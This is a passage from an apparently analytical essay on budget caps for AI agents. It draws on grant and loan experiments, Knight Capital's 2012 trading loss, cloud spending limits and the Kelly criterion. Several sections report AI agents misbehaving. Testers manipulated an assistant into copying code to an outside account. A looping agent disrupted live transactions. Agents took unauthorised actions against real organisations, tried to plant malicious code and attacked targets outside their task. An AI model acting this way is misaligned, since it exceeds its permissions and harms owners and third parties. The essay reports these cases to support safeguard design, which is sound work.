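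*Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) studied grants in Nigeria that were at least 250 times as large. The government's YouWiN! business-plan competition attracted almost 24,000 applications in its first year. The best plans won outright, and a lottery then picked 729 more winners from 1,841 semi-finalists. Winners received about $50,000 on average, in four payments that depended on reaching basic milestones. The table shows the results three years after they applied.

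| | New businesses, without grant | Effect of winning | Existing businesses, without grant | Effect of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still or newly operating | 54% | +37 points | 76% | +20 points |
| Ten or more workers | 11% | +23 points | 17% | +21 points |
| Average number of workers | 3.8 | +5.2 | 5.6 | +4.4 |

These effects are large and the opposite of what we would expect if too much money ruined young companies. They shrank but persisted more than three years after the last payment and during an economic crisis, which suggests that winners were not hiring people only to qualify for the next payment.

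The effect on profits is much less certain. An index combining several measures of sales and profits rose, but monthly profits in the third year were only about 20,000 naira higher for new businesses and 32,000 naira higher for existing ones, and neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero. Winners received about 7.7 million naira on average, so the monthly returns were roughly 0.3% and 0.4%. Even the top of the margin of error, about 0.8% and 1.5%, is well below the returns in Sri Lanka. This gap is consistent with diminishing returns, but the countries and businesses were different, and McKenzie limited the influence of extremely high profits, which may hide the most successful winners. Much of the money also went into employment, at a cost of about $8,500 per job.

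In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) used a cut-off to study US Department of Energy research grants to small companies. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, while a second grant of about $1 million had little effect. Only companies that had won a first grant could apply for a second, and some chose not to, so the two results come from somewhat different groups of companies.

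Large companies sometimes receive money almost by chance. *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) examined eleven companies that had won or settled lawsuits. The payments did not improve the companies' investment opportunities, but managers still tended to keep the money in the company instead of returning it to shareholders. The paper attributed this to managers protecting the company's independence and their own jobs. Eleven cases can't show how common this behavior is, but they support Jensen's argument about spare cash better than the startup studies do.

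### Who gains from the same grant?

An average return is a poor guide to any one recipient's return. In Sri Lanka, returns were higher for owners with more ability, and businesses owned by women had no positive return. The most direct evidence on ability comes from India, where Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, studied whether neighbours could predict who would use a grant well.

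Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), an earlier draft with slightly different figures, reports that the researchers put 1,345 owners of very small businesses into groups of about five neighbours. Each owner ranked the others by how much a grant of 6,000 rupees, about $100, would increase their monthly profits. A lottery then gave the grant to a third of the owners.

The average recipient earned an extra 9.4% of the grant each month, or about 564 rupees. Recipients whom their neighbours had ranked in the top third earned 24–30%, or about 1,450 to 1,800 rupees. A typical small loan in India cost about 2% a month at the time, so the top third could have borrowed the money and earned far more than they paid in interest.

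Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reran the analysis and found one coding error, which did not change the main conclusions. Their tables give the results for all three groups. Each figure here is the monthly change that the grant caused, as a share of the grant.

| Neighbours' ranking | Business profit | Household income |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +2.5% | −7.5% |
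| Middle third | +4.5% | +0.1% |
| Top third | +24.2% | +30.2% |

Low-ranked recipients therefore gained little, if anything. The data don't show whether they lost money, because the margin of error for their monthly profits runs from a loss of about 10% of the grant to a gain of about 15%.

Another comparison gives more reason to suspect losses. It groups people by how much a statistical model predicted they would gain from a grant, based on facts such as their education, wealth and existing profits. After Masetto and Ubfal corrected the coding error, grant winners in the third with the lowest predictions had about 2,000 rupees less monthly household income than non-winners in that group. That monthly difference equals a third of the grant, so wasting the grant can't fully explain it. The loss disappeared when the analysis used the logarithm of income, which reduces the influence of very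 high incomes, so a few households may account for it.

A low return on a grant may not mean that the owner ran the business badly. High-ranked recipients put about 15% more of the grant into their businesses, while low-ranked ones spent more on household needs such as food, medicine and education. High-ranked winners also worked about nine hours a week more than similar owners without a grant, so part of their measured return to capital came from longer hours. Hussam and colleagues point out that neighbours may have recognised who was most short of money as well as who was most talented.

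The neighbours' rankings were also less reliable when the researchers said the rankings would influence who got a grant. Owners then favoured their families and close friends, and their rankings matched the facts 24–35% less closely. Paying people for truthful answers made their rankings of others more accurate.

Experts in Nigeria were worse than the Indian neighbours at predicting who would do well with a grant. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, reports that YouWiN! semi-finalists with lower-scored plans did just as well with the grants as those with higher scores. The scores, and facts about the applicants and their businesses, barely predicted which firms would grow fast. All the semi-finalists had already passed two rounds of selection, which would have left fewer differences among them to detect.

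### When a larger loan does harm

An experiment in Egypt provides clear evidence that extra money can harm some recipients. For *Big Loans to Small Businesses* (2023), Bryan, Karlan and Osman worked with a lender whose loan officers had judged 1,004 existing borrowers suitable for much larger loans. A lottery decided whether each could borrow about twice or about four times as much as last time. Borrowers offered the larger amount made 9% more profit on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

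To find out who gained, the researchers used borrowers' responses to 50 statements about their personality, given before the lottery, along with tests of memory and reasoning. They trained a statistical model on half of the borrowers to predict the effect of a larger loan, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 100 different splits. So a borrower's own later profits never influenced the prediction for that borrower.

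The larger loan raised profits by 55% of the comparison group's average among the quarter of borrowers predicted to do best, and lowered them by 52% among the quarter predicted to do worst. For every 100 Egyptian pounds that the top quarter gained, the bottom quarter lost about 95. Borrowers in the bottom quarter also cut about two employees each and were 7 percentage points less likely to stay in business. Most borrowers between these two extremes seem to have done reasonably well.

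Bryan and colleagues think the bottom quarter were too optimistic. These borrowers agreed more strongly with statements such as "I tend to act first and worry about consequences later". Their willingness to take risks may have helped them when loans were smaller, since they earned more than the future top performers when both were offered the smaller loan. A larger loan may then have let them take so much risk that their expected profits fell. The personality answers fit this explanation, but the researchers could not test whether extra risk had stopped being profitable.

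A lender that gave large loans to those who had done best with small ones would therefore have chosen many of the wrong borrowers. Loan officers would have chosen badly too. They expected 46% of the future top performers to default on a large loan, compared with 28% of the future poor performers, according to J-PAL's *Winners and Losers* (2023), a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. Every borrower repaid. The lender profited from the larger loans and expanded the programme, so a loan can benefit the lender even when it halves the borrower's profits.

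### Are agents like small businesses?

Returns diminish for both AI agents and grant recipients. AISI found that each further gain in an agent's success rate took twice as many extra tokens as the one before, and the grants in Sri Lanka, Nigeria and the United States suggest a similar decline. But extra money can bring a low return without doing harm, and only the Egyptian study clearly shows it leaving some recipients worse off than they would have been with less.

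Ability also matters for both AI models and business owners. When METR gave six models the same $10,000 limit, four made real gains and the two oldest made none. Similarly, in India, the same grant earned a great deal for some owners and almost nothing for others. In both cases, the choice of recipient may matter more than the amount. The top third of owners in India earned about three times the average return, while doubling the grant in Sri Lanka raised the gain by less than a fifth.

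Quick feedback probably helps both business owners and AI agents make good use of extra resources. Sri Lankan owners put about two-thirds of the cash they invested into stock, and a shopkeeper can see fairly soon whether stock is selling. Agents gain most from extra compute when they can check their own work. But none of these grant experiments varied how quickly owners learned their results, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on quick feedback.

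The comparison is weaker on incentives. A shopkeeper who wastes a grant has less money to live on, and in Egypt a borrower who doesn't repay can go to prison. An agent loses nothing when it wastes its owner's money, which removes one reason for caution. It also has no family to feed, so it doesn't need to divert money from the business, as many grant recipients did. These differences could push an agent's results in opposite directions.

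Failing businesses also close, which limits their losses. Of the existing Nigerian businesses that did not win the lottery, 24% had stopped operating three years later. But an agent may continue until it reaches a limit or a person stops it, like the two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification.

Businesses also differ from one another far more than copies of an agent do. Suppose a third of owners earn 27% a month on a grant and the rest earn nothing. An investor who funds 900 of them can count on an average of about 9%. But 900 copies of one agent tend to make the same errors, so in the extreme case the investor earns 27% on all of them or nothing on any. The expected return is the same, but the risk is much greater. However, the investor can learn much more about the rest by testing a few copies than by testing a few owners.

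The amounts are also hard to compare. A $200 grant is much less than a company could let an agent control, but it more than doubled the typical Sri Lankan business's capital. The Egyptian experiment compared loans of one size with loans about twice as large, while AISI raised agents' token budgets twentyfold. If doubling a loan can halve some borrowers' profits, the results of a modest increase can't reliably predict those of a twentyfold one. The firm experiments therefore show what could go wrong with a larger budget, but not how large the effect would be for an agent.

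### The missing experiment

A direct test would give identical agents randomly assigned budgets and measure both loss and output. The grant and loan experiments mostly measure profit, which combines loss and output into one number. An owner whose profit didn't change may have left the money in a drawer, or may have made $1,000 on one purchase and lost $1,000 on another. Both cases have the same return to capital but very different loss-to-output ratios.

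Existing tests of agents have similar gaps. METR plotted improvement against spending but did not count damage, and the final balance in Andon Labs' simulated shop combines gains and losses, as profit does.

Agents are easier to experiment on than shopkeepers in one way. Researchers can run copies of an agent on the same task at every budget, but they can't observe the same shopkeeper both with and without a grant. Using copies keeps differences between tasks and between agents from affecting the comparison. In a real market, though, the copies would compete for the same customers, so researchers would need many separate markets and a lottery to decide which budget each one got.

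Researchers would have to change the budget while keeping the agent's tools and permissions the same, because otherwise they couldn't tell which had caused the extra damage. They would also need to record what each agent spent, since an agent that leaves a larger budget untouched provides no evidence of what spending more does. And they would need a checker that the agent can't see or influence, so that convincing wrong answers count as losses.

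Testing several models would show whether weaker agents resemble the bottom quarter of Egyptian borrowers. One model's losses might be small relative to its output at $500 but large at $50,000, while another that looked worse at $500 might improve with the larger amount. An experiment that reported only the average across models could miss both changes.

Such an experiment would be affordable. Suppose a larger budget raises the error rate from 2% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, researchers would need about 3,800 different tasks per budget if each budget had its own set, and fewer if every task ran at every budget. Repeating fewer tasks would not work as well, because an agent that fails a task once often fails it again. At $10 an attempt, the average for AISI's hacking tasks, three budgets with separate sets would cost about $115,000, compared with the $34 million that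 McKenzie's lottery gave away.

Even 3,800 tasks would be too few to measure losses from rare disasters. To estimate those losses, researchers would have to work out the worst an agent could do with each budget, whether or not it happened in the experiment.

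## Does a cap on resources also cap the harm?

If an agent can only spend money, a cap on its budget also caps the harm it can do. An agent with $500 on a prepaid card and no other tools could spend it all on useless things or scams, but its owner would lose at most $500. Similarly, when Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google, it could have lost no more than that, because shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts.

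Few agents can only spend. Most can also send emails, change files or update a database, and the damage these actions do has little to do with their price. Suppose an agent has a spending cap of *B* dollars, each action costs at least *c* dollars, and one action can do up to *S* dollars of damage on top of its price. Then:

- number of actions ≤ *B* / *c*
- loss ≤ *B* + (*B* / *c*) · *S*

A cap limits how many actions an agent can take, but not how much harm each error can do. If *S* is zero, the loss can't exceed the cap. But if an email costs one cent to send and can do up to $20 of damage, a $500 cap allows 50,000 emails and a loss of about $1 million. Lowering the cap to $5 reduces the worst case to about $10,000. But if a single email could leak the company's customer list and cost it $5 million, the $5 cap would still allow 500 emails, any of which could cause that loss.

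Serious damage can cost very little money. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which staff from Mandiant, Google's security company, convinced a client's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then copied sensitive code to an outside account that the testers controlled. Copying code costs almost nothing, so no practical spending cap would have prevented this. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) reports that an AI model found a five-step attack on a test copy of AISI's research platform for under £150 in tokens.

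### The accounting agent

The $50,000 bill in Pogorelec's title came from an agent that nobody had attacked. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes the case, and Churchill (2026) recounts it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company had asked an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger, and had let it read and change the company's billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and its tool for formatting the record failed. It repeatedly tried to fix the record, making more than 15,000 calls to other software in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent disrupted live business transactions.

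That is at least four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. A hard cap of $500 would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, in well under a minute, and saved 99% of the money.

It is less clear that the cap would have prevented the disruption. Churchill attributes it to the agent's ability to change live systems, which could have caused it in at least two ways. If thousands of repeated attempts overloaded the databases, stopping after 150 would have prevented most of the trouble. If one of the first attempts damaged a record that other transactions relied on, the cap would have come too late, because the agent had spent only about $3 by then. Churchill argues that an agent that could only propose corrections would still have wasted some money but could not have affected live data.

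A hard cap can itself cause damage by stopping an agent partway through a task. For example, moving money between two accounts in a ledger takes two entries. If the agent runs out of budget after the first, the books will be wrong unless the database treats both entries as a single change.

### A limit with no automatic stop

A similar accident happened in automated trading in 2012. Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, explains what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

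Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code reused an on/off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last one, where the setting still activated Power Peg. Power Peg had originally stopped once it filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and did not test the function again.

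On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up holding $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of 74 others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, and would have passed it within a second if the position grew at an even pace. But the limit wasn't linked to anything that could stop orders. Knight's main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, so people had to watch it, and it didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but the software kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. During the search, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated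 Power Peg on those servers too.

The US market access rule, 15c3-5, already required better controls. The SEC adopted it in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset limits on total credit or capital, both for each customer and for the broker itself. They must also block orders that look erroneous, such as duplicates, and review their controls at least once a year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

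An automatic stop would have worked well here. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, so at the same rate a stop at $2 million would have limited the loss to about $140,000. The cap would have limited Knight's loss because a broker that holds more shares loses more when prices move against it. It would have been less directly connected to the harm to others. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have, while others got better ones.

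Many limits on cloud spending today have the same weakness as Knight's. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes how an attacker used a forgotten access key to make over 60,000 requests overnight, running up a bill 13 times the account's $1,400 spending cap. On Amazon's cloud service, such overruns can happen because activity logs record a request within minutes, but its cost appears in billing data about a day later (InfoQ, 2026). The accounting agent's whole run took less than an hour, so a cap based on day-old billing data would not have saved any of the $50,000.

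### Falling prices

A cap in dollars allows more actions every time prices fall. In the formula above, *c* gets smaller, so *B* / *c* grows even though the cap stays the same.

AISI lets agents use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI published the cost of such a run on several models in July 2026, as part of a comparison of open and closed models, and Crosley quotes the figures. The last column shows how many tokens an $85 cap would buy at the same rates.

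| Model | Cost of 100 million tokens | Tokens for $85 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | $85 | 100 million |
| GLM-5.2 (estimate) | $46 | 185 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 7.1 billion |

An owner who switched from Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek V4-Pro and left the cap alone would therefore let the agent do about 71 times as much. The bill would still be at most $85, so the owner's money would be as safe as before, but the cap would do much less to limit other harm, such as the agent sending thousands of unwanted emails.

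However, more tokens don't always make an agent more capable. Neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro completed the attack. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, so extra tokens might not have taken it much further. But GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for a little over half the price. AISI used advertised prices and ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

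Prices also fall within a single family of models. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written for Claude Mythos Preview, and by October 2026 it charged $10 and $50 for Mythos 5 and 5.1. The same dollar cap now buys 2.5 times as many tokens. If task length has an elasticity of 0.65 with respect to tokens, as on AISI's hacking tasks, the extra tokens would let an agent handle tasks about 80% longer, before counting any improvement in the model.

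The price is also easy to misjudge. In April, the technology writer Drew Breunig estimated that one 100-million-token run on Mythos Preview cost $12,500, by charging every token at the higher price for text the model writes. Crosley instead scaled up AISI's figure for Opus 4.6 and got a few hundred dollars. If the true cost was five times that of Opus, or $425, a $12,500 cap meant for one run would have allowed 29.

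### Caps on each copy

A cap on each agent doesn't limit a group's total spending unless something also limits the number of agents. Suppose a company runs ten agents, each capped at $100 a day, and expects to spend at most $1,000 a day. If each agent can start ten helpers, each with its own $100 cap, the group can spend $11,000 a day without any agent exceeding its cap. Rule 15c3-5 avoids this problem by requiring thresholds for the broker as a whole. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm.

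Extra copies also make it more likely that at least one succeeds at something its owner wants to prevent. Kimi K3, an open model, completed AISI's simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Crosley calculates that, at that rate, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. For a model that succeeds three times in ten, the chance is 97%. A cap of 100 million tokens per attempt does not affect either figure. Copies often make the same mistakes, so real attempts may not be independent, which would lower the chance.

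A company can solve part of this problem by capping the total resources of all the agents it runs. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from two others, one where several organisations run agents on a shared platform under agreed rules, and one where agents meet on the open internet, which no central authority governs. Organisations sharing a platform would have to agree on a total cap and trust someone to enforce it, and nobody could impose one on the open internet. Reid and colleagues also warn that groups of agents might replicate or take over shared infrastructure. A cap that each company sets for its own agents would do little about failures that arise when many companies' agents interact.

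### Tests under a low budget

Owners often use tests to decide what an agent may do, but testers may cap an agent's resources much lower than owners do. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens on each of its standard hacking tasks so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

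Six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt after AISI removed the limit. On the simulated network attack, the best models were still improving at 100 million tokens, 40 times the standard limit. Recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so low-budget tests underestimate the most capable agents the most.

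If an owner grants permissions based on a test at 2.5 million tokens and then lets the agent use 100 million, the test is weak evidence of how the agent will behave. This is a reason to keep a cap, set at the budget used in the test. But the owner's cap can't restrict anybody else. Anyone can download an open model and run it on private computers with as large a budget as they can afford, and AISI estimates that the leading open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking.

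An agent can also become more capable while its cap stays the same. In AISI's tests, an early version of Mythos Preview completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10 with the same token budget.

### Resources that nobody granted

A cap on an account limits only what an agent uses through that account. If the agent finds a password or gets access to another computer, it can use resources that its owner never gave it, and someone else may pay for them. The developer's agent described earlier did this on a small scale when it searched a computer for passwords.

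Other agents have gone beyond what testers intended on the real internet. Crosley describes AISI's August 2026 report on 122 runs of a hacking test in which agents had internet access and lacked the developers' usual safeguards against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one, the agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm and stressed that the versions tested are not commercially available. Anthropic reported four incidents in which a misconfigured test led to its models gaining access to outside companies' systems.

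In a later simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs by compromising software they relied on. AISI thinks the model may have done this partly because it recognised that the targets weren't real, but can't rule out the same behaviour in real conditions.

These tests measured whether agents used access they hadn't been given, not how much extra computing power or money they obtained, and they don't show agents building up resources over time. Still, the results show that an owner can't assume a capable agent will use only what it has been granted, so a cap is reliable only if technical barriers enforce it.

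### What caps do well

Despite these weaknesses, caps have an advantage over most other safeguards because they work even if nobody understands what the agent is trying to do. Knight's technicians spent 45 minutes looking for the cause of the unwanted orders, but an automatic stop would not have required them to find it. The same spending cap applies whether the agent has misread its instructions, got stuck in a loop, or come under an attacker's control. It is much harder to monitor an agent's reasoning or judge whether its goals are safe, and people can get it wrong. A cap is also easy to test, since an owner can set it to a few cents and see whether the agent stops.

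Caps can also give people time to notice a problem. If an agent can make at most *r* calls a minute and its owner takes *t* minutes to notice the problem, it can make at most *r* · *t* calls before then. The accounting agent made more than 250 calls a minute. With a limit of ten a minute, its 15,000 calls would have taken 25 hours. An owner who noticed after an hour would have paid for 600 calls, or about $2,000, instead of $50,000.

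This benefit depends on someone paying attention. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg before the market opened that day, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Slowing an agent down also doesn't help if its first call does the worst damage.

A cap on the number of actions is most useful for agents that make many small, fairly independent errors, such as booking the wrong meeting or issuing a refund twice. The total damage from these errors grows with the number of actions, so a cap gives the owner a known maximum loss. A cap also makes a rare catastrophe less likely, but it doesn't reduce the damage if one happens.

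A hard cap also reduces useful output, because it stops useful runs along with runaway ones. AISI found that agents solved some hacking tasks only after it raised their budgets.

A cap limits the severity of harm only if it applies to what causes the damage. A limit on payment size restricts how much one wrong payment can cost, just as Knight's position limit could have restricted its trading loss. To limit other kinds of damage, such as a deleted database or a revealed secret, the owner has to restrict what the agent can change or disclose.

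### Thresholds on training compute

Some laws also set thresholds for computing power, but use them to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

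Developers may exceed this threshold as long as they meet the extra duties, so it is not a cap. It uses the amount of training as a rough sign of how capable a model may be, to help regulators decide which models deserve closer attention. It doesn't limit how many copies of the model run, how long they work or what they can change.

An agent's run also uses far less computation than the EU's threshold. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter (adjustable number) it uses, so a run of 100 million tokens with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^19 operations. Even if the law counted such runs, reaching the threshold would take about 500,000 of them, while the accounting agent did its damage in less than an hour.

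A threshold on training compute also doesn't account for how many tokens a model can use when it runs. The same model can do much more with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so a model just below the threshold might outperform one just above it if its owner gives it a much larger token budget. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

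## How should a cap be set and raised?

An agent's owner has to decide what to cap, where to set the cap and what would justify raising it. It is sensible to start by capping how much the agent may risk on one decision, because staking too much can make even a competent agent lose money.

### How much to stake on one decision

Suppose an agent wins 55% of its bets, and each bet either doubles the stake or loses it. It always stakes the same share of its current balance. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which share makes a balance grow fastest over a long series of such bets:

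best share = chance of winning − chance of losing = 0.55 − 0.45 = 10%

The table shows what happens to $1,000 over 100 bets. The typical balance comes from winning exactly 55 of them.

| Share staked | Growth per bet | Typical balance | Average balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | $1,455 | $1,647 |
| 10% | 0.5% | $1,650 | $2,705 |
| 20% | About 0 | $986 | $7,245 |
| 30% | −1.6% | $198 | $19,219 |

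The agent is equally skilled in every row, but at a 30% stake it typically loses four-fifths of its money. The average balance still rises with the stake because a few lucky runs end with enormous sums. An owner with one agent gets only one run, so the typical balance is the better guide.

People make this mistake too. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a coin they knew would land heads 60% of the time. The best stake was 20% of the balance, yet 18 people bet everything on a single toss at some point, and 28% of the group went bust.

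The possible gain and loss from a business decision are rarely equal. An agent that buys stock might earn 20% when a purchase goes well and lose the whole price if the supplier is a fraud. In general, the best share of the balance to stake is the chance of winning divided by the share of the stake lost in a bad outcome, minus the chance of losing divided by the share gained in a good one. If 90% of purchases go well, the best stake is 0.9/1 − 0.1/0.2, or 40% of the balance. If 85% go well, it is 10%, and below about 83% the agent shouldn't buy at all.

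The best stake depends heavily on the agent's accuracy, so an owner who overestimates the accuracy will set the limit too high. If the agent in the table really wins 52% of its bets, staking 10% slowly loses money, while staking 5% still makes some. The owner would need roughly 1,100 bets to distinguish 52% from 55% with reasonable confidence. Many gamblers therefore stake half of what the formula recommends, which in this example reduces the growth rate by only a quarter.

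The limit also has to fall after losses. If an owner sets the stake at a tenth of the balance at each new high but never lowers it, the agent has about a 2.7% chance of going broke between one new high and the next. After 25 increases, the balance would be about eleven times its starting level, but the agent has a 50% chance of going broke before then.

Kelly's formula applies to the money the owner can't replace, which may be much more than the agent's balance. A company that can afford to lose $500 may reasonably let an agent stake all of it. But the company also needs to add up the stakes of similar agents, because they can all make the same mistake. If ten copies of an agent each spend 3% of the company's funds with the same fraudulent supplier, the company loses 30%.

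### How much a clean record allows

An owner can base a limit on an agent's record, even if the agent hasn't yet made a serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *e*, the chance of completing *n* independent tasks without one is (1 − *e*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* tasks without a serious error, the owner can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

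Suppose a serious error costs $5,000 and the owner will accept an expected loss of $10,000 before the next review. Then:

further tasks allowed = tolerable loss ÷ (cost per error × 3/*n*)

After 300 clean tasks, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, or $50 of expected loss per task, so the owner can allow 200 more. After 3,000 clean tasks, the bound is 0.1% and the owner can allow 2,000 more. With these figures, the owner can make each new stage two-thirds larger than the last if the last was clean.

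After an error, the agent can move on to a smaller next stage instead of starting over. If it makes one serious error in its first 500 tasks, the 95% bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the next stage shrinks from 333 tasks to about 210.

The $10,000 is an expected loss, and the actual loss could be higher. If the true error rate is 1%, the agent will make two serious errors in 200 tasks on average, but it has about a 32% chance of making three or more. An owner who can't afford to lose $15,000 should therefore allow fewer tasks.

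The rule also depends on reviewers noticing any serious errors. If they catch only half of them, 300 apparently clean tasks justify 100 more, not 200. Some errors take months to appear, like the oversized cloud database whose owner noticed it only when the bill arrived. Recent tasks therefore shouldn't count until there has been time to find their mistakes. Repeated runs of the same task also count for less than different tasks, because an agent often gets the same result each time.

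Most importantly, the next tasks must be about as hard as the previous ones, and the agent must keep the same permissions. A larger budget tends to break this assumption because owners use it to assign harder work. A good record in one kind of work is also weak evidence about another. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5.2 used needlessly powerful tools on 3.1% of healthcare tasks but 14.3% of tasks involving computer infrastructure. An owner who widens an agent's permissions or switches to a new model should start a new count.

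Testing can't produce enough evidence for very expensive errors. If one error could cost $5 million, an owner with the same $10,000 tolerance would need 1,500 clean tasks to justify one more task. It is more practical to remove the permission that makes such an error possible, or to have a person approve each use of it.

### Releasing resources in stages

Venture firms face a similar problem, because they learn whether a startup can use money well only after giving it some. Staged financing releases money in rounds, each conditional on results so far.

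Suppose a company is considering ten agent projects that cost $100,000 each. Two will each produce $400,000 of value, and the rest will produce nothing. If the company funds all ten in full, it loses $200,000. If it first spends $20,000 on a trial of each project, and the trials identify the two good ones, it can spend the remaining $80,000 on each of those two and gain $440,000. If the trials also pass four of the eight bad projects, the gain falls to $120,000. If they pass all eight, the company loses $200,000, the same as if it had funded every project in full from the start.

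Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on companies more often, by leaving less time between funding rounds, in industries with more research spending and fewer tangible assets. Companies in these industries are harder to judge from outside, and it is harder to recover money from them if they fail. For agents, this suggests shorter stages where mistakes are hard to see or undo.

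But investors who rely on small trials may favour ideas that are easy to test. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that after cloud computing made some kinds of company much cheaper to start, investors gave small amounts to more startups, supervised them less and abandoned more of them. They shifted money towards ideas whose prospects became clear quickly and gave a smaller share to complex technologies. A company that gives agents more resources only after quick successes could similarly neglect valuable work that takes months to assess.

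A trial can also mislead if performance with few resources doesn't predict performance with many. In the Egyptian loan experiment, the borrowers who did worst with large loans had earned more than the eventual top performers when both groups had small loans. Each stage should include a few closely supervised tasks at the next stage's budget, so the owner doesn't have to extrapolate.

### Limits that give way

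Raising a cap in stages works only if the owner is willing to stop. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe how state-owned firms in socialist economies could overspend because they expected the state to cover their losses.

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that even a lender that cares only about profit can have this problem. Suppose a lender puts $100,000 into a project, which then needs another $100,000 before it returns $150,000. The project loses $50,000 overall, so the lender would not have started it had it known the full cost. But the first $100,000 can't be recovered, and spending the second brings back $150,000, so the lender loses less by continuing than by stopping. Borrowers who expect the lender to continue have little reason to avoid slow, wasteful projects.

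In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, dividing credit among many small lenders makes bad projects harder to rescue, which discourages borrowers from starting them. It also discourages some worthwhile but slow projects.

A strict limit may not make an agent more careful, as it would a borrower, but the agent's owner faces the same temptation as a lender to keep funding unfinished work. After an agent has spent $900 of a $1,000 budget on an unfinished task, another $200 to finish it looks like a bargain, and a further extension may look like one too when that $200 runs out. The owner can guard against this by deciding beforehand what progress would justify an extension and by having someone other than the agent's user approve it.

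### Hard and soft caps on cloud services

Many owners run their agents on cloud services that charge by use. Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that these services should stop at a monthly limit unless the customer deliberately turns the limit off. A warning email is not enough, because a program can run up thousands of dollars in charges overnight before its owner reads the email.

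The usual objection to a hard cap is that it can shut down a business's website or application. Willison expects that most customers would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. This is probably right for personal projects and experiments, but an online shop could lose more from a day offline than from such a bill. Making the cap the default protects customers who haven't thought about the risk and still lets the shop choose differently.

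Several providers now offer hard caps. The table compares those described in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, *Spend Management* from the website host Vercel, and the documentation of OpenAI and Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

| Provider | What happens at the limit | How to restart early |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | It pauses new requests to one service in one project | Lift the cap by hand |
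| AWS | It pauses the project | Raise the limit |
| OpenAI | It refuses requests and returns an error | Raise or remove the limit |
| Vercel | It pauses the live version of all the team's projects | Restart each project by hand |

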